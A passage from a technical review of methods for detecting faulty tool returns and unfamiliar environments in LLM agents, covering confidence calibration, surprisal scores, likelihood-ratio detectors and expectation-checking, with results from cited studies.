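Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut this to 0.971 bits. Training minimises surprisal, so it should produce a correction this simple, provided the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved some steps in this argument and only made others plausible, but the results matched its predictions. Models lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, because they couldn't estimate in advance where the reasoning would lead. They also lost it after reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than accurate probabilities.

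The world model in *MLE-World* fits the favourable case well because it is trained only to predict text and its first token gives the predicted outcome class. Training penalises its errors only on the tasks in its training data, so by the same argument its confidence should be roughly right on those tasks but not necessarily on others.

Most agents run on models with further training, and these tend to be overconfident on hard questions. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how sure they were of their answers to six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. On easy questions the models were often underconfident.

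One set, LifeEval, varies difficulty without changing the question. The model guesses the age at which a person will die, given their sex and current age, and states its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years of the actual age. Life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82.

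If confidence in tool returns behaves the same way, it will fall in an unfamiliar environment, but by too little. A threshold set in familiar conditions would then miss many of the wrong predictions. On LifeEval, the average gap between confidence and true probability was 3.7 points for reasoning models and 15.0 for chat models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and questions based on a life table are very different from predicting tool returns, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models or for tool returns.

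### Three things an agent can be confident about

A world model's confidence concerns only what a tool will return, although people often read it as a sign that the action is right or that the task will succeed. For example, when an agent is about to cancel an order, the model can correctly predict that the tool will return "order cancelled" even if the agent has picked the wrong order. Cancelling the right order also doesn't guarantee that the customer will end up with what they wanted, because the task can still fail later.

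*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between accurate predictions and good decisions can be arbitrarily large. An arbitrarily small error in the world model can reverse the choice between two nearly tied actions. A model can also get every next state wrong and still value every course of action correctly, if its errors concern things that don't affect the outcome.

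They propose to follow the world model only when

predicted advantage − bound on model error − estimation error > 0

Suppose the model predicts that a refund will save the shop $5 compared with a replacement, but 95% of past predictions of this kind were off by up to $8. The agent should then stick with its usual choice, however confident the model is about what the refund tool will return.

They tested the rule on three tool-calling benchmarks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, success was 69.1% without a world model and 22.5% when the agent always used one. Using the world model only when it was confident raised success to 35.1%, still far below the result without it. The rule above reached 78.1%. Filtering by confidence worked better on the other two benchmarks, raising success from 65.0% to 88.6% on API-Bank and from 56.3% to 82.4% on NexusRaven.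 Filtering forecasts by confidence can therefore help or hurt, and the agent can't tell which from the confidence alone.

The rule comes with a guarantee, but developers have to estimate the error bound from past cases, and the guarantee applies only if new cases resemble those. That condition fails in an unfamiliar environment.

### Training agents to forecast success

An agent can also learn to predict the outcome of the whole task directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct state at every step how likely it was to succeed in the end. The main training reward for a stated confidence c was

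1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward favours honesty. If the real chance is 20%, saying 20% earns 0.84 on average and saying 50% earns 0.75.

In the first experiment, the agent trained on recorded runs. The table shows how well its confidence separated steps in successful runs from steps in failed runs, in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld (a set of text-adventure games).

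| AUROC | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The gains are large, but most long runs fail, and a predictor using only the step number and how much the agent had written did better in two of the three environments. When Hathidara removed the effects of these two factors, the scores after training were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so training had added information beyond them.

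Training also made the entropy of the agent's own words a misleading signal. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. Afterwards, it scored 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, which is worse than guessing, so the agent was now more certain of its wording on steps from failed runs than on steps from successful ones. A monitor that relied on this entropy would have needed replacing after training.

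In the second experiment, the agent trained while playing ALFWorld. The gap between its stated confidence and the actual success rate shrank from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so much of this improvement came from the agent learning to state lower confidence, which fell from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%.

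Comparing several attempts at the same task is more informative, because confidence that reflected how an attempt was going would be higher in the attempts that succeeded. In ALFWorld, training brought no detectable improvement on this measure. It did improve how well the agent's confidence predicted which tasks it would fail, and this improvement appeared at the first step, before the environment had responded to any action. Such an early forecast is useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but it can't reflect a change in how a tool behaves. In TextWorld, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task over the first three steps, so the ALFWorld result may not be general.

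### From single steps to whole runs

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole run, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows this with a simple example. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is correct for each step, so the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

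For two steps with success rates p1 and p2 and a correlation of ρ between them, the chance that both succeed is

p1 p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, and 85.5% of the time if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the exact chance that all of them succeed only if each probability is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. Treating that result as the run's chance of success also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents often retry and recover.

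Probabilities of observations are easier to combine. A world model predicts each tool return given everything before it, so multiplying its probabilities, or equivalently adding the surprisals, gives its probability for the whole sequence of returns. But this doesn't measure how likely the task is to succeed.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports experiments in which overconfidence contributed more to calibration error than correlation between mistakes did. When models answered chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error was 16 to 20 points per question but 36 to 53 points for the whole chain. In the one condition where mistakes were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed 47 points and the correlation about 5.

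In the same study, agents estimated at every step the chance that the whole run would succeed. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require searching several documents.

| Agent and task | Early in the run (points) | Late in the run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
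| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

Every agent became more overconfident as its run went on, though the late-run figure for Gemini is based on only 13 steps. This is partly because easy runs finish early. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit, and the agent didn't lower its forecast to match.

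In ALFWorld, both agents were underconfident about individual steps by 11 to 31 points, and this got slightly worse late in the run. An agent can therefore be overconfident about a whole run even when it is underconfident about each step.

An average over all steps hides the agent's overconfidence late in the run. After the researchers corrected the HotpotQA forecasts with a single adjustment for all steps, the overall calibration error fell from 12.5 points to 2.8, but the late overconfidence barely changed. A developer who checked only the overall figure would trust the agent most in the later steps, where its forecasts were worst.

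### Tool returns as evidence

Asking the agent isn't the only way to estimate whether a run will succeed. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, start from the usual success rate and update it with simple facts about each tool call, such as whether it ran, whether it changed anything, or whether a search found new documents. They combine these with measures of the model's uncertainty about its own output. Each piece of evidence e changes the odds by a ratio learned from past runs:

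log odds of success = log usual odds + Σ log [P(e | success) / P(e | failure)]

For example, an agent might succeed 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If 10% of calls fail in successful runs and 30% in unsuccessful ones, one failed call divides the odds by three, to 0.5 to 1, and lowers the chance of success to 33%.

A surprising return shouldn't always change the forecast of whether a run will succeed. If a lookup error occurs in 1% of calls in both successful and failed runs, a surprise monitor would assign it a surprisal of 6.64 bits. But the ratio of its probabilities in the two kinds of run is 1, so the forecast shouldn't change.

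The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but repeated errors often have the same cause. In a simplified model with K equally correlated uncertainty scores, Vazhentsev and colleagues show that adding the scores exaggerates the evidence by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ. For ten steps with a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7. One version of their method therefore rescales the evidence from earlier steps.

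Tests in 15 environments measured how well the method ranked failed runs above successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The version with rescaling averaged 0.45, slightly ahead of 0.42 for logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. How much the tool evidence helped depended on what the checks measured. In MuSiQue, a question-answering task, adding it to the agent's stated confidence raised the score from 0.32 to 0.44, largely because the checks detected searches that found nothing new. In CRAG, another question-answering task, the checks didn't record this, and the tool evidence alone was no better than random.

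The simpler version, without rescaling, kept nearly all its accuracy when the agent's model or the surrounding software changed within the same kind of task. Moving between web browsing and desktop use lowered the scores of the methods tested by 0.08 to 0.23. Moving between household tasks and software engineering brought the scores close to zero, even though the researchers used only checks that both environments share. A failed check that is routine during debugging can be a sign of real trouble in another environment.

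For the move between web and desktop, unlabelled runs from the new environment were enough to recover most of the lost performance, because they showed what normal scores look like there. For the larger move, the method needed 10 to 15 runs with known outcomes before it outperformed the raw uncertainty scores. That isn't many, but someone first has to notice that the environment is new, and the agent has to finish those runs without a reliable warning.

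## Scoring tool returns by how improbable the model finds them

A monitor can wait for a tool's return and have a language model assign a probability to each token in it, so it doesn't need to write out a forecast before the call. The surprisal of those tokens measures how unexpected the return was. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Jiachen Xu and colleagues tested this by using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to score tool returns in the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent with 16 tools looks up and changes customers' orders.

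### Two scores for one return

Xu and colleagues score each return twice. S0 is the surprisal per token when the model has read only the tool's description. S1 is the surprisal per token when it has also read the conversation so far, including the shop's policy, the customer's request and all earlier tool returns. For a return x with |x| tokens,

S_k(x) = −(1/|x|) log2 P(x | c_k), for k = 0 or 1

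G(x) = S1(x) − S0(x)

where c_0 is the tool's description and c_1 adds the conversation. G is normally negative, because the conversation helps the model predict what an order record will contain. It was negative for all 53 of the normal returns they scored.

Some invented figures show how the scores respond to different faults. Suppose a correct order record has 20 tokens and an error message has 5.

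| Illustrative return | Total bits, description only | Total bits, with conversation | S0 | S1 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 60 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Error message | 30 | 25 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 60 | 40 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong order status | 60 | 21 | 3.0 | 1.05 | −1.95 |

The error message doesn't look like an order record, so S0 doubles. Without the conversation, the wrong payment identifier is as probable as the right one. The right one appears in the conversation, so only S1 and G rise. The wrong status is "delivered" for an order that is still pending. Because the customer has complained about waiting, "delivered" is half as probable as "pending", which adds one bit of surprise. Averaged over 20 tokens, that bit raises G by only 0.05, and the increase would be smaller for real order records, which are longer. Averaging hid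 the model car's slipping wheels in much the same way.

G is also close to the text version of Zollicoffer and colleagues' inequality, which would raise an alarm whenever G was above zero. That rule would have raised no false alarms on the 53 normal returns. Xu and colleagues report how often each fault raised G but not how often G became positive, so we can't tell whether the rule would have caught the faults.

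### Three faults in the same order record

The researchers replayed each task's reference solution, the correct series of actions supplied with the benchmark, up to an order lookup partway through. They then inserted either the correct record or one of three faulty returns:

- the error message that the environment produces when the lookup fails
- a record with a payment identifier that has the right format but doesn't belong to this customer
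- a record with the order status changed to another of the seven legal values

Everything before the lookup was identical, so any difference in the scores came from the return. Of the 114 tasks, 53 were suitable, though some of those lacked the field required for one of the faults.

| Fault | S0 rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
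| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

The failed call is easy to detect. Xu and colleagues got the same separation by scoring only the first token of each return, so a program that checks whether a return begins like a record would probably work as well.

The wrong payment identifier raised G in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier was already in the conversation. G never rose in the other six cases, where the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details. The signal therefore depends on what the agent has already read, and an agent that looks things up in a different order could receive the same false record and have nothing to compare it with.

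The result for the wrong order status is close to chance, since a fair coin would give at least 26 heads in 46 tosses about 23% of the time. The conversation usually didn't state the true status, so the model had to infer it from the customer's description or the shop's policy. Sometimes nothing in the conversation ruled out the false status. Surprisal detected tool returns that were malformed or contradicted visible text, but not those that were false but plausible.

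A failed call also raised the scores of later returns, even though those returns were correct. In all 51 tasks where another return followed the failed call, that return had a higher G, by a median of 0.12 bits per token. The effect fell to 0.04 bits one call later and 0.01 after that. Neither kind of false record had a consistent effect on later returns. A running total would therefore count a failed call several times, but later returns would not consistently add to it after a false record.

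These counts are not detection rates, because Xu and colleagues compared each faulty return with the correct return to the same call. A monitor on a live agent would not have the correct return, so it would have to judge a wrong identifier against the ordinary variation between order records. The study also sets no alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many normal returns would trigger a false alarm.

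### False records that change the next action

The researchers also measured how each return changed the probabilities of the agent's next action, which could be a call to any of the 16 tools or a reply to the customer. After a correct record, the agent was usually almost certain what to do, with a median entropy of about 0.007 bits out of a possible 4.09. The researchers therefore looked separately at the cases where the agent had at least a little doubt. In those cases, the most probable action changed in 15 of 22 after a failed call, 6 of 20 after a wrong status and none of 16 after a wrong payment identifier.

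They also recorded which tools the changes led to, this time counting all cases and later steps. After a failed call, 16 of 28 changes were to tools that read the data again, and 14 of those repeated the failed lookup. After a wrong status, none of the 15 changes was to a tool that reads the data again. Nine were to tools that write data, eight of them to the same tool.

This is expected if the agent treats the record as accurate. The shop's policy allows different actions for different statuses, so a false status can make the wrong action look permitted, and nothing in particular prompts the agent to check it. False statuses are the fault that surprisal detects worst, and they are also the most likely to lead to a mistaken change.

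The action probabilities sometimes helped where surprisal didn't. In two cases, a wrong status took the agent from near-certainty about which tool to use to considerable doubt, and the largest increase in entropy was 1.73 bits. But these probabilities can miss serious mistakes because they cover only which tool the agent picks, not what it enters. If a wrong payment identifier led the agent to refund the wrong card using the right tool, the probabilities would not change.

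Xu and colleagues tested one model in one simulated shop, with faults in one type of tool return. They forced the agent to follow the reference solution after the fault, so the results show its immediate preferences, not whether it would have completed the task. Two calls after the lookup, the reference action was no longer the agent's first choice in a third to a half of cases, even when the record was correct.

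The larger limitation for detecting unfamiliar environments is that these faults occurred in a familiar one, where the tools, rules and record format never changed. A new tool might return correct records in an unusual format, which would raise S0 although nothing was wrong. An old tool might keep its format but change what a field means, which might raise neither score.

### What surprisal adds to simpler checks

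A text search can find tool calls that return error messages, so no model is needed for these, and agents already notice most of them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and the rate hardly varied between timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. The rate was 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded, so their own suspicion is not a reliable alarm.

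Surprisal could therefore add most when a tool returns a wrong but plausible value, though it can detect only some of these values. It would help with the payment identifier, which contains no error message and matches the tool's schema. A rule that compares the identifier with those in the customer's profile would probably work at least as well, but with surprisal, developers don't have to write a separate rule for every field.

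Where developers can write rules, these can provide stronger evidence than surprisal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) addresses responses that are well formed and report success but don't answer the request. Its method, SilentGuard, looks for tests that prove a response can't be right. For instance, a count of paid orders can't be larger than the count of all orders. High surprisal doesn't prove that a return is wrong, since an improbable return may be correct. But SilentGuard can't detect a wrong response that passes all its tests, and under faults it mostly reports that the answer can't be determined instead of finding the right one.

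Better detection also doesn't guarantee better results. In the simulated shopping tasks in *RITE* (2026), a program that checked for silent errors made agents notice and refetch wrong values more often, but improved their final success only slightly.

### Why the agent's own words are different

It is tempting to score the agent's own words instead, because the model computes their probabilities anyway. But the model draws those words from its own forecast, so their surprisal can't show that the forecast is wrong. Entropy is by definition the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from the forecast itself, so for a forecast p with entropy H(p),

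average excess surprise = Σ p(w) × (−log2 p(w)) − H(p) = 0

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) points out that excess surprise is useless for detecting a model that confidently repeats itself. Each repeated word has a probability near 1, so its surprisal and the entropy are both near zero. The difference between them, which is the excess surprise, is therefore also near zero, whether the words are true or false.

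The researchers tested this on artificial streams of tokens, 100 of each kind. A monitor that added up the excess raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. The total drifts at random even when nothing is wrong, and checking it repeatedly gives it many chances to cross the threshold. A monitor that also looked for repeated text caught every loop and raised no alarms on healthy streams, but the researchers had built the streams to show this difference.

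Even a better score may need a new threshold for each kind of task. In a follow-up, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026), Ettifouri and colleagues combined uncertainty with repetition and other features. To limit alarms to just under 5% of calibration runs, they needed a threshold of 11.4 on one set of mathematics problems and 47.7 on a harder set.

Tool returns come from outside the model, so their excess surprise can be informative. If q is the true distribution of a tool's returns and p is the model's forecast, then

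average excess surprise = KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) − H(p)

The KL divergence measures how wrong the forecast is. The other two terms compare how varied the returns are with how varied the model predicted they would be. For the order lookup that began to fail half the time, the sum is 2.33 + 1.00 − 0.08 = 3.25 bits, as before. But if the returns are much less varied than predicted, the sum can be zero or negative even though the forecast is wrong.

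Mixing the agent's words with the tool's would also distort the scores. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers written by themselves and by each other, and every model's entropy was lowest on its own text. The difference was 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token among models of around 70 billion parameters, and essentially zero among models of around 2 billion. An average score over a whole conversation would therefore depend on how much of it the agent wrote. Their experiment didn't include agent runs, where the model's own words alternate with large amounts of tool output.

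### Foreign data can look more probable than familiar data

Image models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to new data of the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Surprisal averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so average surprisal was about 3,300 bits per image lower for the house numbers.

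The reverse did not happen, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. The original result also appeared in two other types of model, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token.

One explanation is that the house numbers are simpler. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on earlier work that splits the difference into parts. If P is the familiar data, Q the foreign data and M the model,

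surprisal on Q − surprisal on P = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where both surprisals are averages. Even if the model fits the familiar data perfectly, the difference can be negative when the foreign data is less varied. This happens if the gap in entropy is larger than KL(Q ‖ M).

A broken tool can be less surprising than a working one. Suppose a search tool normally returns "no match" a quarter of the time and otherwise returns one of 48 equally likely records. "No match" then has a surprisal of 2 bits and each record 6 bits, for an average of 5. If the tool breaks and always returns "no match", the average drops to 2. Subtracting the entropy, which is the normal 5-bit average, doesn't help, because every call then scores −3 bits and a CUSUM total that can't fall below zero would stay at zero.

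A monitor can catch this if it also looks for surprisal that is too low. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether data has the usual surprisal for the model, instead of assuming that low surprisal means familiar data. The test caught the foreign data in several of the hard cases from their earlier paper. For the search tool, ten "no match" results in a row would normally happen about once in a million sequences of ten, so the test would flag them. It needs several calls because one "no match" is ordinary. The flag could also be a false alarm, since the agent may have a good reason to search for ten things that don't exist.

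Other replies combine the likelihood with a second measurement. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) adds an estimate of how many directions an image can vary in, because a model can assign very high density to a region of possible images so thin that it almost never generates an image from it. This explanation depends on continuous values, so it doesn't carry over directly to text, where each token has a probability rather than a density.

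Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image, using more noise when the image looks less like the stored familiar examples. The noise makes unfamiliar images complicated and therefore improbable. Their method worked about as well when they replaced the image with pure noise of the same strength, so the useful information came from the comparison with stored examples. A company with a store of normal tool returns could make that comparison directly.

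For language models, one remedy is to compare two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability a general model gives a text by the probability given by a copy fine-tuned on familiar text. A high ratio means that fine-tuning didn't help the model predict the text, which suggests that the text is unfamiliar.

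| AUROC, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | Raw likelihood | Ratio of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts against film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts against longer film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Known against new requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages against spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The score of 0.008 means the foreign text almost always received a higher probability than the familiar text. This was largely because the review sentences were much shorter than the newsgroup posts, and each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Dividing by the number of tokens, as Xu and colleagues do, should remove most of that effect. The spam result was the opposite because many spam messages contain deliberate misspellings, to which both models assign low probability.

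The ratio was less dependable on short texts such as questions, and many tool returns are even shorter. When Zhang and colleagues used models fine-tuned for mathematics and law to spot questions from other fields, the ratio computed on the question alone gave AUROCs from 0.13 to 0.97.

G is the same kind of ratio on a logarithmic scale. It compares one model with and without the conversation, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare two models on the same text. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on a company's normal tool returns could combine the two methods. The copy would assign high probability to returns that are normal for those tools, and comparing its probabilities with the general model's would correct for text that is hard to predict anywhere.

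### No direct test on unfamiliar tools

No published experiment appears to have compared the surprisal of correct returns from familiar and unfamiliar tools, which would be the most important test of this idea. Some evidence suggests that surprisal tracks familiarity with text in general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that OLMo, a model with public training data, gave higher probabilities to statements whose word sequences were more common in that data. But a tool the agent has never called can still return text made up of common words.

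A tool return may score as improbable because it contains rare words, even if the agent calls that tool every day. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, studied 15,155 metaphorical words that people had rated for novelty. They compared surprisal from eight models with a count of how common each word is. The count predicted the ratings better than surprisal from any of the models, even though surprisal takes the whole preceding sentence into account. A surprisal monitor may likewise react more to an unusual product name than to an unusual situation.

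The perplexity figures from Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, though they are for game states, not tool returns. Raw boards from the unfamiliar Sokoban and FrozenLake averaged more than 7 bits per token, against 3.5 for the familiar WebShop. But Sudoku, also treated as unfamiliar, averaged only 4.0 bits, and 2.9 with coordinates added to the board. A threshold low enough to flag Sudoku with coordinates would also raise false alarms throughout WebShop.

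High surprisal in a new environment may not mean the model is doing badly there. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of a model saved at different points in training. Versions with lower perplexity were also more accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The model had become more confident, so its remaining mistakes had very high surprisal.

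A direct test would not be hard to set up, because Guo and colleagues already have a model trained on thousands of online services, along with 49 services it never saw. The model could compute the surprisal of each service's real responses. Researchers could then set a threshold that flags 1% of normal responses from known services and count how many responses from the new services exceed it. They would need to score successful and failed calls separately, because the model predicted the new services' error messages so well that those messages might have the lowest surprisal of all.

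## Written expectations checked after each action

A monitor can measure surprise without probabilities if the agent writes down what it expects from each action and a checker compares that text with the result. This suits agents built on commercial models, which developers can usually query but not inspect. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, developed such a check to save money rather than to raise alarms. If an agent calls its model before every action, the developer pays each time for the model to read the whole history again. Planning several actions in one call is cheaper, but the agent then can't use the results of earlier actions to choose later ones.

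The method, expectation–observation consistency verification (EOCV), has the agent plan up to five actions at once and write a short expected result for each. Software carries out the actions one by one. At the first mismatch between the expected and observed results, it discards the remaining actions, and the model plans again from the latest observation.

### A cup and a closed oven

In one episode of ScienceWorld, the text-based science lab, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plans to put a glass cup in an oven and turn the oven on. For the first action it writes the expectation "You move the glass cup to the oven." The lab returns a message that the cup can't go there because the oven isn't open. The software detects the mismatch and cancels the remaining actions, which were to close the oven, turn it on and wait. The agent then opens the oven and tries again.

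An agent that wrote no expectations had planned the same move and got the same reply, but it carried on. It switched on the closed oven, waited and then looked at it. The lab accepted all of these actions, so only the first reply showed that anything was wrong.

For text, EOCV uses an embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector (a list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. If e is the vector for the expectation and o the vector for the observation, their similarity is

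cos(e, o) = (e · o) / (|e| |o|)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A similarity above 0.6 counts as a match. For images, the vision-language model that runs the agent also compares the written expectation with the new picture. In one household task, a robot expected to pick up a pear from a counter, but the next image showed no pear, so the software cancelled its trip to the sofa.

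| Average reward (0–100) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per model call | 88.81 | 89.37 | 66.94 |
| Several actions, no checks | 83.58 | 82.56 | 56.56 |
| Several actions, checked (EOCV) | 88.56 | 88.87 | 67.77 |
| Tokens EOCV saved against one action per call | 35% | 31% | 29% |

(EB-Habitat is a simulated household robot that sees through a camera. The token counts are weighted by price.)

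The checks recovered nearly all the reward that unchecked batches lost, and the agent still used about a third fewer tokens than one that acted step by step.

### What expectations add to failure messages

The oven's reply is an obvious failure message, so a simpler rule could have caught it. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested an agent that plans in batches and replans only when the environment reports a failure. EOCV scored 3.73 points higher than this agent on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B (five of 134 tasks) and 5.21 points higher on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though it used more tokens. Written expectations seem to catch something that failure reports miss, but it isn't clear what. Both text mismatches that the paper prints in detail begin with a reply that the action didn't work.

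The practice of checking expectations after each action long predates language-model agents. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) traces "immediate expectations", the expected effects of the last action, to work from 2007. In the paper's version, designers list the most important effects with an expected value for each, and a monitor compares those values with the actual state of the environment.

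In *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes its whole plan as a Python program. Each subgoal ends with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. For example, after the step for picking up lettuce, the program checks that the agent is holding lettuce. If it isn't, the model receives a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three interactions. The model then revises the plan and resumes partway through.

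An assertion needs no similarity threshold, but it can test only what code can read, and it may run several actions after the problem began. An assertion that the agent is holding the lettuce also passes whenever that is true, even if everything else in the environment has become unfamiliar. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on ALFWorld, EOCV achieved a higher reward than AdaPlanner while using fewer tokens.

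### Mismatches on ordinary tasks

A single mismatch probably can't warn of an unfamiliar environment, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, because mismatches are common even on these ordinary benchmark tasks. Only 66.78% of the checked text observations and 28.55% of the checked images were consistent with the agent's expectations. About 12% of all text steps, including those that EOCV doesn't check, ended in a mismatch. At that rate, if mismatches were independent, 92% of 20-step runs would contain at least one.

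The mismatch rate also depends heavily on the agent. On the same ScienceWorld tasks, 34% of checked observations were mismatches for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for GPT-5.5.

Most of the image mismatches came from ordinary action failures. Two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of expectations and images, and the robot's action had failed in 232 of them. The checker's verdicts matched the labels in 202 of those cases, but in only 44 of the 68 where the action had succeeded.

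These counts also show how often the checker itself was wrong. They reproduce its published recall of 87.07% and precision of 89.38% exactly if every failed action was a real mismatch and every successful one a real match:

recall = 202 / 232 = 87.07%

precision = 202 / (202 + 24) = 89.38%

On that reading, the checker rejected 24 of 68 correct expectations, a false-alarm rate of 35%. That rate is acceptable for a planner, since each false alarm leads to one extra model call, but it would be too high if a person had to investigate each alarm.

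The text checker did far better, with 100% precision and recall on ALFWorld, and 96.46% precision and 100% recall on ScienceWorld. But the agent's instructions include example replies for the actions, such as "You heat the tomato 1 using the microwave 1", so the agent can copy the wording and change the nouns. With an undocumented tool, a correct expectation worded differently from the actual reply would get a lower similarity score, and a threshold of 0.6 might not work.

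Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, come closest to a test in environments that really are unfamiliar. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Their agent writes a program that predicts the result of each action, and the software abandons the current plan at the first wrong prediction. With Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games, removing this check lowered the score from 72.9% to 52.4%. (The score combines the levels completed with how few actions they took, compared with first-time human players.)

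Without the check, 58% of all actions came after a mismatch in the same plan. In one game, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. It took another 42 actions after the first mismatch, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy.

In these games, a mismatch revealed a rule the agent hadn't learned. The mismatches could disappear once it had learned the rules, and in one game the final program reproduced 99.6% of what had happened. But every game was new, so the experiment can't show how often the check would flag a mismatch in a familiar one. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of software with several users.

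### The actions that escape the check

EOCV skips actions whose results are hard to predict. In ALFWorld, the agent is instructed to write "unpredictable observation" for actions such as looking around, examining an object, going somewhere or opening something. Skipped actions made up 64% of steps in the text environments and 59% in the visual one. In ALFWorld alone, the share was 76% to 80%. An agent needs these actions most in an unfamiliar environment, so the check would be off for much of the time when a warning would be useful.

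The agent skips some checks to save tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on ALFWorld, checking every action left the reward at 94.78 but raised token use from 2.45 million to 3.96 million, slightly more than the agent used when acting one step at a time. A monitor could avoid some of this increase by recording mismatches without making the agent replan, although the agent would still have to write the extra expectations.

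Many of the skipped results are at least partly predictable. When the agent opens a drawer, it gets a reply that the drawer is open, followed by a description of the contents. The agent can't know that it will find a watch, but it can expect the drawer to be open and either to contain listed objects or to be described as empty. A reply that placed the agent in another room would be a clear sign of trouble, but EOCV wouldn't check it.

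The agent can also decide which actions to skip. On 400 labelled actions, its choices had precision and recall above 99% against the fixed list. Labelling a result unpredictable expresses uncertainty before the action, much like high predictive entropy, so a sudden increase in such labels might also be a warning. However, this result shows only that the agent can identify opening a drawer as unpredictable, not that it would notice when a normally predictable tool had changed.

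### What the agent should write down

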